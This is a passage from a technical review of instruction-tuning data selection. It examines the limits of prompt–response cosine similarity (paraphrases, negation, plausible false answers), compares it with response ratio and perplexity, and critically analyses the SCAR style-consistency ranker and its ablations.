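Cosine similarity to the instruction can be higher for a response that only restates the question than for one that answers it. If the instruction is "Why does ice float on water?", then "What makes ice float on water?" is a useless response and "Its molecules sit further apart than in the liquid, so it is less dense" is a good one. The useless response should have the higher cosine because it shares nearly all of the question's content words, while the good one shares almost none.

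Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, using SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are paragraphs of text. They had a language model paraphrase each question, added the paraphrases to the pool of possible answers, and prompted an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B, to retrieve the answer. The table shows how often the right paragraph ranked first and how often it ranked in the top five.

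| Texts added to the pool | First, original model | First, retrained model | Top five, original model | Top five, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 70.6% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| Random other questions | 68.5% | 70.2% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
| Paraphrases of the questions | 1.4% | 47.0% | 77.8% | 89.0% |

The original model almost always ranked something else, typically the paraphrase, above the answer. The answer still reached the top five in most cases, so the rankings did reflect the topic. But they favored text similar to the question over text that answered it, despite an explicit instruction to do the opposite.

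The columns for the retrained models support the reply about non-linear encoders. Myntti and colleagues trained the same model further on SQuAD, sometimes including a paraphrase of the question among the non-matching texts. This raised the share of questions the model got right from 1.4% to 47%, with little loss in ordinary retrieval performance. Training on the same data without the paraphrases did not produce this improvement. So an encoder can learn part of the difference between a question and its answer, but only if its training requires it.

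Few real training pairs have a response that only repeats the question, but many responses repeat most of the instruction because the task requires it. A corrected sentence or a lightly edited program, for example, looks much like the original. A high-cosine filter tends to favour these tasks. A high-IFD filter has roughly the opposite bias, as the Alpaca data showed.

One-word answers have the reverse problem. "No" is a correct and complete answer to "Is 91 a prime number?", because 91 is 7 times 13, but it is the wrong answer to "Is 97 a prime number?" Both pairs would get almost the same cosine, because the questions are nearly identical and the encoder, which embeds the response on its own, gives "No" the same vector both times. That cosine would probably be low, since "No" has no mathematical content.

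Myntti and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, show how hard such matching can be even without paraphrases in the pool. They tried eight embedding models, each with 47 instructions, and the best combination ranked the right answer first for 21.4% of the questions. Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B did so for 5.9%, compared with 72.4% on SQuAD. The gap arises partly because the answers are short, and partly because the science questions take some reasoning, while a SQuAD paragraph usually mentions the subject of its question. With paraphrases in the pool, the best result on ARC-Challenge fell to 6.2%.

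### Wrong answers on the right topic

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) explains why cosine similarity should miss many factual errors. Contrastive training pulls texts together when they share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, and a false answer can share all of these with a true one. The paper gives the example of answering "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney" or "Canberra", which are both Australian cities and fit the question equally well in form.

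Marín collected 212 questions on programming, finance, medicine and other subjects, with verified answers. A non-expert then answered the same questions from memory, at about the same length. Marín also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers, and took 500 more pairs from HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers written by ChatGPT. The table shows how often the question had a higher cosine with the correct answer than with the false one. Guessing would give 50%.

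| Encoder | False answers from memory | False answers by Claude | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 96.6% |
| gte-small | 69.3% | 73.6% | 88.4% |

The first row shows the encoder that Necula and colleagues use. It does better than chance, so cosine contains some information about correctness. But the average gap in cosine between the correct answers and those from memory was only 0.044. A selector has to compare pairs with different instructions, and their cosines may differ by much more than that for reasons unrelated to correctness.

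Cosine scored the correct answer higher 87.8% of the time for questions about how something in the world works, and 56.9% of the time for technical questions whose answers follow a fixed pattern, such as what a database command does. In explaining how the CRISPR gene-editing tool works, for example, the non-expert used terms from protein folding, which moved the answer's vector. But a wrong explanation of the SQL command GROUP BY can use the same terms, in the same order, as a right one. All the answers from memory came from one person, so the exact figures may not hold for other people's mistakes.

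Cosine does even worse on common misconceptions. TruthfulQA pairs each of its 817 questions with a true answer and a popular false one. Marín found that a randomly chosen true answer had a higher cosine with its question than a randomly chosen false answer only about 36.5% of the time, so a high-cosine filter would have favoured the false answers. Style seems to be part of the reason, since the true answers are longer and more hedged than the false ones.

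Comparing the response with something more informative than the question has not worked well in tests either. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compared responses with the source documents they were supposed to follow. Sinha set the cut-off to catch about 95% of the unfaithful responses, then counted how many faithful responses the detector flagged by mistake. When the unfaithful responses were answers swapped in from other questions, a detector that combined embeddings with two related measures flagged no faithful responses. On HaluEval, embedding similarity alone flagged all of them. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model acting as judge, flagged only 7% of the faithful responses there, although it also caught fewer of the false answers (67%). With a looser cut-off that caught the same 67%, embedding similarity would still have flagged about 78% of the faithful responses.

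Sinha and Marín get opposite results on HaluEval, but one compares the responses with the source document and the other with the question, so we can't tell from the benchmark alone how easily similarity detects such errors. The result is clearer for swapped answers, which resemble mismatched training pairs and which similarity caught easily.

Cosine similarity can fail to distinguish knowledge from invention even when the response is compared with a correct reference answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asks language models about individual researchers and compares their responses with reference biographies. Responses that showed knowledge of the person had a mean cosine of 0.88 with the reference. Those that did not, excluding refusals, had a mean of 0.80. The two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them, because an invented biography of a computer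 scientist still discusses computer science. A training filter has less information, since it compares the response only with the request.

### Negated answers

Suppose the instruction is "Can penguins fly?" The response "Penguins can fly" repeats the question's words, and "Penguins cannot fly" changes one of them. There is no reason to expect the true answer to have a higher cosine similarity to the instruction.

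*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which cosine similarity ranks a contradiction above an emphatic agreement. With MPNet, a strong general encoder, "Global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real."

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how common this is. He took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether each encoder placed the first sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence.

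| How people rated the pair | Share of cases where the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| Very dissimilar | 99.27% |
| Roughly similar | 51.57% |
| Very similar | 22.75% |

The encoders placed a negation about as close to the original statement as a loose paraphrase. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar case in which a reference answer remained close to its negation. These tests compare pairs of statements rather than instructions with responses, but they are still relevant to the filter because two responses with nearly the same vector must have nearly the same cosine with any instruction.

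The encoder may well encode the negation, but the cosine score can barely reflect it. For example, suppose two vectors have 100 coordinates, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and differ in sign only on the five that carry the negation. The 95 matching coordinates add 0.95, the other five subtract 0.05, and the cosine is 0.90. If those five had 19 times the weight of the others, the two parts would cancel out and the score would be zero.

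Cao's remedy reweights the embedding's coordinates without changing the encoder. For each sentence, he takes a paraphrase and a negation and computes how much each coordinate helps place the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation. Coordinates that help more on average get more weight. This considerably improved the encoders' handling of negation, but Cao recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation matters, since other tasks depend more on the topic.

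*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds related evidence in encoders that match images with text. Adding "not" shifted a concept's text vector by about 31% of its length, and the shifts for different concepts pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The text vectors therefore contained information about negation, and the paper attributes the failure to how vectors are compared.

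Retraining the encoder also helps. NevIR, a test of negation in search, gives a model two documents and two contrasting queries, and counts a success only if the model ranks the documents correctly for both. MPNet scored 8.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it tends to prefer the same document for both queries. Truong and colleagues trained it on sentences alongside their negated and hedged versions, which raised its score to 40.56% but lowered its average on ordinary retrieval tasks from 43.10 to 35.75.

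### Code and formatting

For the instruction "Write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list," a correct response might be a two-line function that calls Python's built-in max. A response that fails could be "The largest number in a list is the number that no other number in the list exceeds." This sentence shares far more words with the instruction, so a general-purpose encoder may well score it higher than the working code.

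The evidence for this case is less direct. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in their test's descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of a leading embedding model from the Qwen3 family fell by 38.9%. If encoders rely that much on shared words, they should do even worse when a request is in English and the answer is in Python. Training on programs can reduce the problem, and Li and colleagues use an encoder made for code when they rank programming data. But similarity still doesn't show whether a program is correct, because a function that calls min instead of max would have nearly the same vector as the correct one.

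The text around an instruction can affect its embedding too. Necula and colleagues put headings such as "Task Definition" and "Input" into the prompt before embedding it. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models on 11 benchmarks, using about 40 wordings of the task prompt for each benchmark. The standard deviation of the results was usually 2% to 6% of the mean, but it reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and task. These figures describe whole benchmarks, not single pairs, but they are a reason to check whether a filter keeps the same examples when the template changes.

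### Response ratio as a rival explanation

None of these tests trained a language model on the selected data, so they don't show how much the errors matter for tuning. Necula and colleagues did train models, and compared cosine with three simpler scores. The four metrics were:

- *Alignment*: the cosine between prompt and response.
- *Response ratio*: the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
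- *Length*: the number of tokens in the prompt and response together.
- *Semantic density*: how rare the response's words are on average. A token that occurs f times in the dataset's responses counts for 1 / (1 + log(f + 1)).

The study used two base models, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two datasets. Natural Instructions is a large set of language tasks with expert-written instructions, and FLAN combines several existing collections of tasks. The study drew a random 10% of the training data from each dataset. For every metric, it trained a separate model on each of the three bins (low, middle and high), which had roughly equal token counts. Two models, two datasets, four metrics and three bins made 48 runs. All of them used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

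A metric did well if its high bin produced lower validation perplexity and better judge scores than its other bins. Response ratio was the most consistent of the four. Its high bin stood out more clearly on perplexity than the other metrics' high bins did, and its judge scores were near the top for every combination of model and dataset.

Cosine depended on the dataset. High similarity looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle bin had the lowest perplexity. Necula and colleagues suspected that cosine was partly standing in for response ratio, so they looked at where the examples with the highest response ratio fell in the cosine ranking:

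| Dataset | Low cosine | Middle cosine | High cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 18.9% | 32.4% | 48.7% |
| FLAN | 30.9% | 49.2% | 20.0% |

On both datasets, the cosine bin that did well also had the most high-ratio examples, which suggests that these examples may explain its result. But a third is not quite the right baseline for these percentages, because the bins hold equal numbers of tokens, not examples, so a bin of short examples holds more of them. This must partly explain why 85.5% of FLAN's high-ratio examples fell in the low bin for length. High-ratio examples also fail to explain the result for semantic density, since FLAN's high-density bin contained 52.5% of them but did not have the lowest perplexity.

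Necula and colleagues then used 24 more runs for a *cross-ablation*, which removes the top bin of one metric and sorts what remains by the other. The results were clearest for Qwen3.5 on FLAN. When they removed the examples with a high response ratio, the middle cosine bin lost its advantage and no longer rivalled the high bin. Removing the examples with high cosine instead hardly changed the curves for response ratio. They conclude that response ratio is probably the more fundamental metric.

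The first half of this result is convincing. High-ratio examples do seem to explain why the middle bin did so well on FLAN. Once those examples were removed, high similarity was again the better choice, which is some evidence that cosine is useful too. The asymmetry is less convincing, because the high-cosine bin on FLAN contained only a fifth of the high-ratio examples, and removing it left the other four fifths in place. Removing that bin was therefore unlikely to change the result for response ratio much, even if cosine were equally important.

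Response ratio may work mainly because it gives the model more to learn from. The median token counts show how different the examples were:

| Dataset and response-ratio bin | Prompt tokens | Response tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, high | 134.5 | 9 |
| Natural Instructions, low and middle | 162.5 | 1 |
| FLAN, high | 44 | 24.5 |
| FLAN, low and middle | 113.5 | 3 |

Going by these medians, responses make up about 36% of the tokens in a typical high-ratio FLAN example and under 3% in the others. The bins have the same total size, so the high bin contains many times more response text, which is where most of the learning signal comes from. This helps a developer with a fixed compute budget, but it doesn't show that high-ratio responses are better per token. The high bin could also have lower validation perplexity for a reason unrelated to quality. If perplexity is averaged over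 all validation tokens, long answers count for more than short ones, and a model trained on longer answers should predict them better.

The one-token answers may also explain why cosine looked good on Natural Instructions. Labels such as "Yes" or "positive" contain almost no information about the topic, so they should have low cosines with their prompts. On such data, a high-cosine filter may mostly remove labels and keep longer answers.

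FLAN often uses the same material in both directions. One example asks for the highlights of a news article, and another asks for an article based on some highlights. Cosine is the same when the instruction and response are swapped, so the two pairs should get similar scores apart from the effect of the task wording. But if the article has 700 tokens and the highlights have 50, the response ratio (response length divided by instruction length) is about 0.07 for the first pair and 14 for the second.

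Necula and colleagues ran each setup with a single random seed and deliberately stopped training early. The bins' judge scores overlapped heavily, so the evidence for response ratio comes mostly from validation perplexity. They caution against using any single metric as a universal filter, since a short answer can be correct and useful. They compared the bins only with each other, not with a random sample of the same size, and did not include response perplexity among the four metrics. The study therefore can't show whether a cosine filter selects better training data than a perplexity filter.

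## Does consistency of surprisal matter more than its level?

A perplexity filter keeps responses at a chosen level of predictability. Li and colleagues argue that a developer should instead keep responses that are about equally predictable and similarly worded, which they call style consistency. They show that models often learn more from answers by a single chat model than from answers by many people. This doesn't establish that consistency is the reason, because the machine-written answers were usually more predictable as well. In their largest comparison on code, much greater consistency brought no gain in pass@1.

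### One set of instructions, three kinds of answer

Style consistency has two parts, linguistic form and instructional surprisal. Linguistic form is how a response is worded and laid out, including its function words, punctuation and bullet points. For each part, Li and colleagues compute a number for every response and take the standard deviation across the dataset, so a low standard deviation means high consistency. For surprisal, the number is the response's perplexity under Llama 3 8B. For form, it is mainly the number of different function words divided by the total number of function words. "The cat and the dog" has three function words, two of them different, so its ratio is 67%.

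They then paired the same instructions with three kinds of answer:

- *Human*: the original answer from LIMA or StackExchange.
- *Referenced*: a chat model's rewrite of the human answer, with orders to keep its meaning.
- *Direct*: the same chat model's own answer, written without seeing the human one.

Going from human to referenced answers should change the form but not the content, and going from referenced to direct answers should change mainly the content. This separation is imperfect. For example, one LIMA question asks why FIFA, football's governing body, opposes instant replay. The human answer gives three reasons and then a history of goal-line technology, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrite keeps only the reasons.

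The researchers removed the instructions whose rewrites changed the perplexity too much, which left 407 LIMA instructions and 944 of 10,000 coding instructions. They tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA sets and CodeLlama 7B on the coding sets, and had GPT-4 rate the correctness of 100 examples from each. In the tables below, "spread" means standard deviation.

LIMA instructions:

| Answers | Function-word spread | Mean perplexity | Perplexity spread | Correctness | Win rate |
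|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.49 | 4.42 | 1.53 | 4.14 | 1.93 |
| GPT-3.5, referenced | 18.43 | 4.02 | 1.52 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 16.06 | 2.51 | 0.64 | 4.16 | 5.67 |
| Llama 2 70B, referenced | 16.51 | 3.51 | 1.45 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, direct | 15.63 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 4.22 | 6.25 |
| Llama 2 13B, referenced | 13.64 | 3.10 | 1.19 | 3.89 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 13B, direct | 14.22 | 2.06 | 0.38 | 3.48 | 6.22 |

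Coding instructions, with pass@1 averaged over Python, Java, JavaScript and C++:

| Answers | Function-word spread | Mean perplexity | Perplexity spread | Correctness | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24.23 | 1.85 | 0.33 | 3.70 | 26.56 |
| GPT-3.5, referenced | 8.16 | 1.84 | 0.33 | 3.70 | 29.82 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 8.14 | 1.78 | 0.30 | 3.45 | 31.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, referenced | 11.90 | 1.81 | 0.36 | 3.54 | 29.82 |
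| Llama 2 70B, direct | 13.52 | 1.57 | 0.28 | 2.71 | 30.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, referenced | 7.46 | 1.76 | 0.27 | 2.68 | 26.61 |
| Llama 2 13B, direct | 8.86 | 1.76 | 0.28 | 1.70 | 26.42 |

With GPT-3.5 as the writer, replacing human responses with referenced ones improved the tuned model on both sets of instructions, and replacing those with direct ones improved it further on both. Li and colleagues attribute the first improvement to more consistent form and the second to more consistent surprisal.

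Llama 2 13B's coding answers were also consistent, but many were wrong, and the model tuned on them did no better than the one tuned on human answers. Li and colleagues conclude that consistency can't make up for poor quality. That holds for code, where running the programs reveals errors. On LIMA, Llama 2 13B's direct answers had the lowest correctness rating but still produced a win rate of 6.22, almost the highest in the table. Those win rates came from a judge model, which may have favored a pleasant style despite the errors.

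### Level and spread fell together

On LIMA, the direct answers were both more consistent and more predictable. Across the seven LIMA sets, mean perplexity and its spread correlate at 0.96, and the win rate correlates at −0.96 with the mean and −0.93 with the spread. Seven datasets are too few to separate two such closely related measures and show which one matters, but the mean fits the results at least as well as the spread.

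Part of this link is arithmetic, because perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal. The same spread in surprisal therefore gives a wider spread in perplexity when the level is higher. Suppose three responses have average surprisals of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 nats. Their perplexities are 3.3, 4.5 and 6.0, a range of 2.7. If each average surprisal falls by 0.6 nats, the perplexities fall to 1.8, 2.5 and 3.3, and their range shrinks to 1.5, although the spread in surprisal is unchanged.

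Dividing the standard deviation of perplexity by its mean roughly corrects for this. The ratio is 0.35 for the human LIMA answers and 0.25 for GPT-3.5's direct ones. The direct answers were still more consistent, but their spread was only about a quarter lower, compared with more than half before the correction.

On the filtered coding data, the spread of perplexity hardly changed across GPT-3.5's three-way comparison (0.33, 0.33 and 0.30), so it can't easily explain a gain of more than four points. Llama 2 70B's referenced answers had the widest spread, 0.36, and still beat the human answers by more than three points. More consistent wording could explain those results, since the spread in function words fell sharply.

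But the same experiment without the perplexity filter counts against that explanation too. It used all 10,000 coding instructions, with GPT-3.5 as the writer:

| Answers | Function-word spread | Perplexity spread | Correctness | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 22.27 | 1.41 | 3.57 | 31.65 | 46.63 |
| Referenced | 7.95 | 0.31 | 3.60 | 31.66 | 48.82 |
| Direct | 7.75 | 0.28 | 3.50 | 35.11 | 49.68 |

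Rewriting the human answers made them far more consistent in form and surprisal without changing their rated correctness. Pass@1 stayed the same, though pass@10 rose by two points. The direct answers were barely more consistent than the rewritten ones, yet they raised pass@1 by 3.5 points. These measures of consistency don't capture what made the direct answers better training data.

The main rival explanation is familiarity. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) hypothesizes that a model learns better from data it is already familiar with. It found that machine-written answers had consistently lower perplexity than human answers to the same questions, whether measured with Mistral 7B Instruct or Llama 2 13B Chat. Models trained on answers by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 also outperformed those trained on human answers.

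The level of surprisal doesn't explain everything either. Ren and colleagues found cases where the answers with lower average perplexity produced the worse model, even with the same questions. GRAPE's success with the most probable responses favours the familiarity explanation, but choosing the most probable response to every instruction may also narrow the spread of surprisal.

A cleaner test would keep the average surprisal fixed and vary only the spread. With several good answers to each instruction, a researcher could build one dataset in which every answer has a surprisal near 0.9 nats per token, and another in which half are near 0.6 and half near 1.2. If consistency matters, the model trained on the first dataset should perform better. Li and colleagues did not run such a test.

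### How the SCAR ranker works

Li and colleagues used these findings to build SCAR, a model that gives each instruction-response pair a score. A developer trains on the pairs with the highest scores. The calculation has four steps:

1. An encoder turns the instruction and the response into vectors, one for each token.
2. *Max pooling* summarises the response's form. For every coordinate, it keeps the highest value found in any of the response's tokens. Two tokens with vectors (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1) give (0.7, 0.9). The instruction plays no part in this step.
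3. A small neural network, called a multilayer perceptron, takes one summary vector for the instruction and one for the response, joined end to end. Its output is meant to represent instructional surprisal.
4. A second small network combines the form vector and the surprisal vector into a single score, R(x, y).

Li and colleagues trained one ranker on 10,000 coding instructions and another on 6,000 general ones, each paired with human, referenced and direct answers. Training teaches the ranker to score direct answers above referenced ones and referenced answers above human ones. For each pair in which yᵃ should beat yᵇ, the loss is

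max(0, α − R(x, yᵃ) + R(x, yᵇ))

where α is the margin by which yᵃ should win. Suppose α is 1 and the direct, referenced and human answers score 2, 1.5 and 0. The direct answer leads the referenced one by only 0.5, so that pair adds a loss of 0.5. The other two pairs already have a sufficient margin and add nothing.

The ranker learns from a pair only if both answers exceed a quality threshold, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of helpfulness and correctness. This stops it from learning to prefer a bad answer because of its style. But it also excludes pairs in which a good answer is ranked above a bad one, so the ranker gets no direct training in recognising errors.

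A further term, the *triplet loss*, is meant to keep form and surprisal apart. Let p be an answer's form vector, c its surprisal vector and d the distance between two vectors. The labels dir, ref and hum stand for the three kinds of answer. The term is

λₚ · max(0, d(p_dir, p_ref) − d(p_ref, p_hum) + βₚ) + λ_c · max(0, d(c_hum, c_ref) − d(c_dir, c_hum) + β_c)

The first half pulls the form of a referenced answer towards that of the direct answer, because the same chat model worded both. The second half pulls the referenced answer's surprisal vector towards the human answer's, because these two answers should have the same content. The βs are margins and the λs are weights.

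SCAR's ranker is trained without perplexity values, so the "surprisal" vector is named for its intended role. The ranker also doesn't measure consistency, which is a property of a whole dataset, because it scores each pair separately. In effect, it learns how much a response resembles GPT-3.5's own answers. Selecting many responses that resemble GPT-3.5's should produce a consistent dataset, but any benefit could also come from other qualities of GPT-3.5's answers.

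### What the network can express that cosine cannot

The network in step 3 is a *relation network*, a design that Sung and colleagues introduced in 2018 for recognising images from only a few examples. Unlike cosine similarity, it learns from examples how to compare two vectors.

For example, let the first coordinate of each vector represent the topic, which is the same throughout. Let the second be 1 for an instruction that asks for code or a response that contains it, and 0 otherwise. A request for code needs code in the answer, but a request for an explanation may reasonably get some code as well. Writing a for the instruction's second coordinate and b for the response's, a network can compute 1 − max(0, a − b):

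| Instruction | Response | Vectors | Cosine | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for code | Contains code | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Asks for code | No code | (1, 1), (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Asks for an explanation | Contains code | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Asks for an explanation | No code | (1, 0), (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |

Cosine similarity must give the two middle rows the same score because it does not depend on which vector belongs to the instruction, but the network can reject one and accept the other.

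This shows only what a relation network could learn, and SCAR's may not have learned it. Neither the main ablations nor the appendices of *SCAR* replace the network with plain cosine, so the paper has no direct evidence that the extra flexibility selects better data. The architecture alone is not enough to select good data, because the ranker that did so badly on Python after learning from human preferences had the same architecture as SCAR.

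SCAR's speed advantage over perplexity is clearer. SCAR took 1.8 minutes to select 1,000 examples from 10,000 on one A100 GPU, while perplexity from Llama 3 8B took 1.5 hours. But perplexity from GPT-2 took only 1.5 minutes, so most of the speedup comes from using a smaller model.

### What the ablations found

Li and colleagues retrained the ranker with parts missing, or with a weaker model writing its training answers. They then used each version to select human-written coding examples. The table shows average pass@1 over the four languages, with random selection for comparison.

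| Ranker | 50% of data | 25% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 31.8 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| No quality threshold | 31.2 | 30.9 | 29.3 |
| No triplet loss | 31.7 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| No referenced answers | 32.0 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| Llama 2 13B answers | 31.2 | 30.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 2 13B answers, no quality threshold | 30.2 | 30.1 | 28.0 |
| Random selection | 30.3 | 30.6 | 28.1 |

Removing one part from the GPT-3.5 version lowered the score by at most 0.6 points. Differences of that size are hard to interpret, because the paper gives two Python scores for the full ranker with half the data, 33.83 in the main results and 32.44 in the ablations.

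Quality mattered most when the training answers were poor. Without a quality threshold, the ranker trained on Llama 2 13B's answers lost its whole advantage over random selection. Li and colleagues explain that such a ranker tends to choose examples that are consistent in style but wrong or unhelpful.

Training the ranker with referenced answers made a large difference on general instructions. With 10% of a machine-written pool, the win rate was 6.61 for the full ranker and 4.44 for one trained without them. In the full ranker, the surprisal vectors of referenced LIMA answers were closer to those of human answers (cosine 0.88) than to those of direct answers (0.83), as intended. Without referenced answers in training, the order reversed, with cosines of 0.89 to human answers and 0.97 to direct ones. The intended order also appeared without the triplet loss, which may be why removing that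 loss did little harm.

### Ranking accuracy

The coding ranker put all three answers to a new instruction in the intended order 98.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the general ranker. Random guessing would get the order right about 17% of the time.

On code, the ranker scored direct answers above referenced ones 98.4% of the time, even though GPT-3.5's direct and referenced answers in the filtered coding sample had almost the same mean perplexity (1.78 and 1.84). Other differences between the answers must have helped, so the ranker's high accuracy doesn't mean that it had learned to estimate surprisal.

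High ranking accuracy did not lead to much better selections of coding data either. A ranker trained on general instructions ordered only 64.3% of the coding answers correctly. Models tuned on its selections from the human-written coding pool averaged 31.5, 31.0 and 29.8 with 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the data, compared with 31.7, 31.0 and 29.9 for the coding ranker's selections. Matching the ranker's training data to the pool mattered more for general instructions. With 10% of the machine-written pool, the win rate was 6.61 for the general ranker and 4.94 for the coding ranker.

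### What SCAR selected

If SCAR works by making surprisal more consistent, the spread of perplexity should fall as it selects a smaller share of a pool. The table gives the mean and spread of perplexity for each selection. The smallest share was 12.5% for code and 10% for general instructions.

| Pool | All data | 50% | 25% | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, human-written | 3.83 / 1.81 | 3.77 / 1.72 | 3.84 / 1.73 | 3.93 / 1.86 |
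| Code, machine-written | 1.67 / 0.31 | 1.74 / 0.31 | 1.83 / 0.34 | 1.94 / 0.35 |
| General, human-written | 5.23 / 3.26 | 4.57 / 2.69 | 4.17 / 2.41 | 3.93 / 2.18 |
| General, machine-written | 2.75 / 1.16 | 2.38 / 0.72 | 2.33 / 0.61 | 2.46 / 0.52 |

The spread fell steadily on general instructions. The exact figures for the human-written pool are doubtful, because another table in the paper shows a fall from 65.70 to 39.58 for the same selections.

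On human-written code, the smallest selection had a wider spread in perplexity than the full pool. Li and colleagues suggest that the ranker had trouble distinguishing surprisal on code, which may explain why performance dropped at that size. On machine-written code, the spread was never narrower than the full pool's. SCAR still beat random selection by 0.5 to 1.8 points of average pass@1 at every size in both coding pools. Its advantage there can't come from more consistent perplexity. Lower perplexity doesn't explain it either, since five of the six selections had a higher mean than the pool they came from. The spread in function words did fall, so consistent wording remains a possible cause.

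The best evidence that consistency of surprisal matters comes from the machine-written general pool. As the selection shrank from 50% to 10%, mean perplexity rose slightly, from 2.38 to 2.46, but its spread fell from 0.72 to 0.52, and the win rate rose from 5.56 to 6.61. However, the wording also became more uniform, and choosing the longest 10% of responses gave the same win rate.

### OLMo and StarCoder

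Li and colleagues also applied SCAR to two public datasets whose creators had already used them to tune models. One was a general collection of 320,000 pairs, used to tune OLMo 7B. The other had 13,000 coding pairs, used to tune StarCoder 15.5B into OctoCoder. The coding score is the average of pass@1 and pass@10 over the four languages.

| Pairs used | OLMo 7B, win rate | StarCoder 15.5B, coding score |
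|---|---|---|
| All (the creators' own model) | 3.86 | 37.85 |
| 10,000 | 5.37 | 39.69 |
| 5,000 | 5.64 | 40.09 |
| 2,500 | 4.08 | 40.14 |

The abstract claims that SCAR can match a full dataset with 0.7% of it, based on the 2,500 pairs for OLMo. These comparisons have no random baseline, so they don't show that SCAR chose the pairs well. They also compare new training runs with models that other teams tuned. For StarCoder, training on 10,000 of the 13,000 pairs produced most of the gain, and that gain could reflect a difference in training settings.

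On MMLU, the OLMo model tuned on all the data scored 38.60, while those tuned on the smaller selections scored between 25.40 and 26.41, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. MMLU answers were scored by matching their text, so the models may have lost the expected format rather than the knowledge. Li and colleagues still report better overall performance for the selections because they average each model's rank over five benchmarks. A lead of 0.1 points on one benchmark then counts as much as a loss of 12 points on another.

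### When one model writes every response

SCAR should help less when the responses already share a style. To check this, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 20,000 StackExchange instructions without seeing the human answers. The table shows average pass@1 over the four languages after tuning CodeLlama 7B on each selection. Tuning on the full dataset gave 35.8.

| Selection | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
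|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | 36.3 | 35.7 | 33.5 |
| Lowest perplexity | 35.7 | 35.2 | 34.0 |
| Random | 35.3 | 35.2 | 33.9 |

SCAR beat random selection by a point or less at the two larger sizes and was slightly behind at the smallest. This fits the claim that SCAR depends on variation in style, but it also fits the possibility that the ranker had only learned to detect GPT-3.5's writing.

The result also helps explain why selecting for low perplexity failed earlier. A model trained on the 12.5% of examples with the lowest perplexity scored only 27.37% in Python when they came from the mixed machine-written pool. With the same rule in this pool, the score was 35.90%, about the same as with random selection. Low perplexity was therefore not harmful in itself. The earlier low score probably came from ranking examples from several sources together, although the two pools also differed in their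 instructions.

### A later test by another team

Li, Wang and colleagues tested SCAR independently in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026). They used each selector to pick 10,000 examples from three datasets of 52,000 to 100,000 examples, tuned two models that could already follow instructions, and averaged the results of five runs with different random seeds. The scores combine six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding.

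| Model and dataset | Random | SCAR | IFD | Superfiltering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca-GPT-4 | 46.06 | 47.99 | 48.92 | 49.39 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 48.03 | 44.29 | 50.19 | 50.35 |
| Llama 3 8B, CoT | 38.65 | 39.53 | 44.30 | 44.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca-GPT-4 | 66.76 | 67.10 | 67.24 | 68.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WizardLM | 64.74 | 65.15 | 64.13 | 65.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CoT | 60.13 | 59.95 | 61.84 | 61.17 |

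SCAR beat random selection in four of the six settings, but its one large loss left the two methods with almost the same average. That loss was with Llama 3 8B on WizardLM, where SCAR trailed random selection on all six benchmarks. Superfiltering, which selects for high IFD, beat SCAR in every setting.

GPT-4 wrote all the responses in Alpaca-GPT-4, and having a single writer may account for some of this. That would explain small gains but not a loss of almost four points. The smaller gaps in the table also call for caution. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* introduces a selector that groups instructions into clusters before choosing among them. On Alpaca-GPT-4 with Llama 3 8B, its score ranged from 45.23 to 50.85 when only the number of clusters changed, which is a wider range than any gap between SCAR and random selection.

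## Does filtering by either signal beat random selection?

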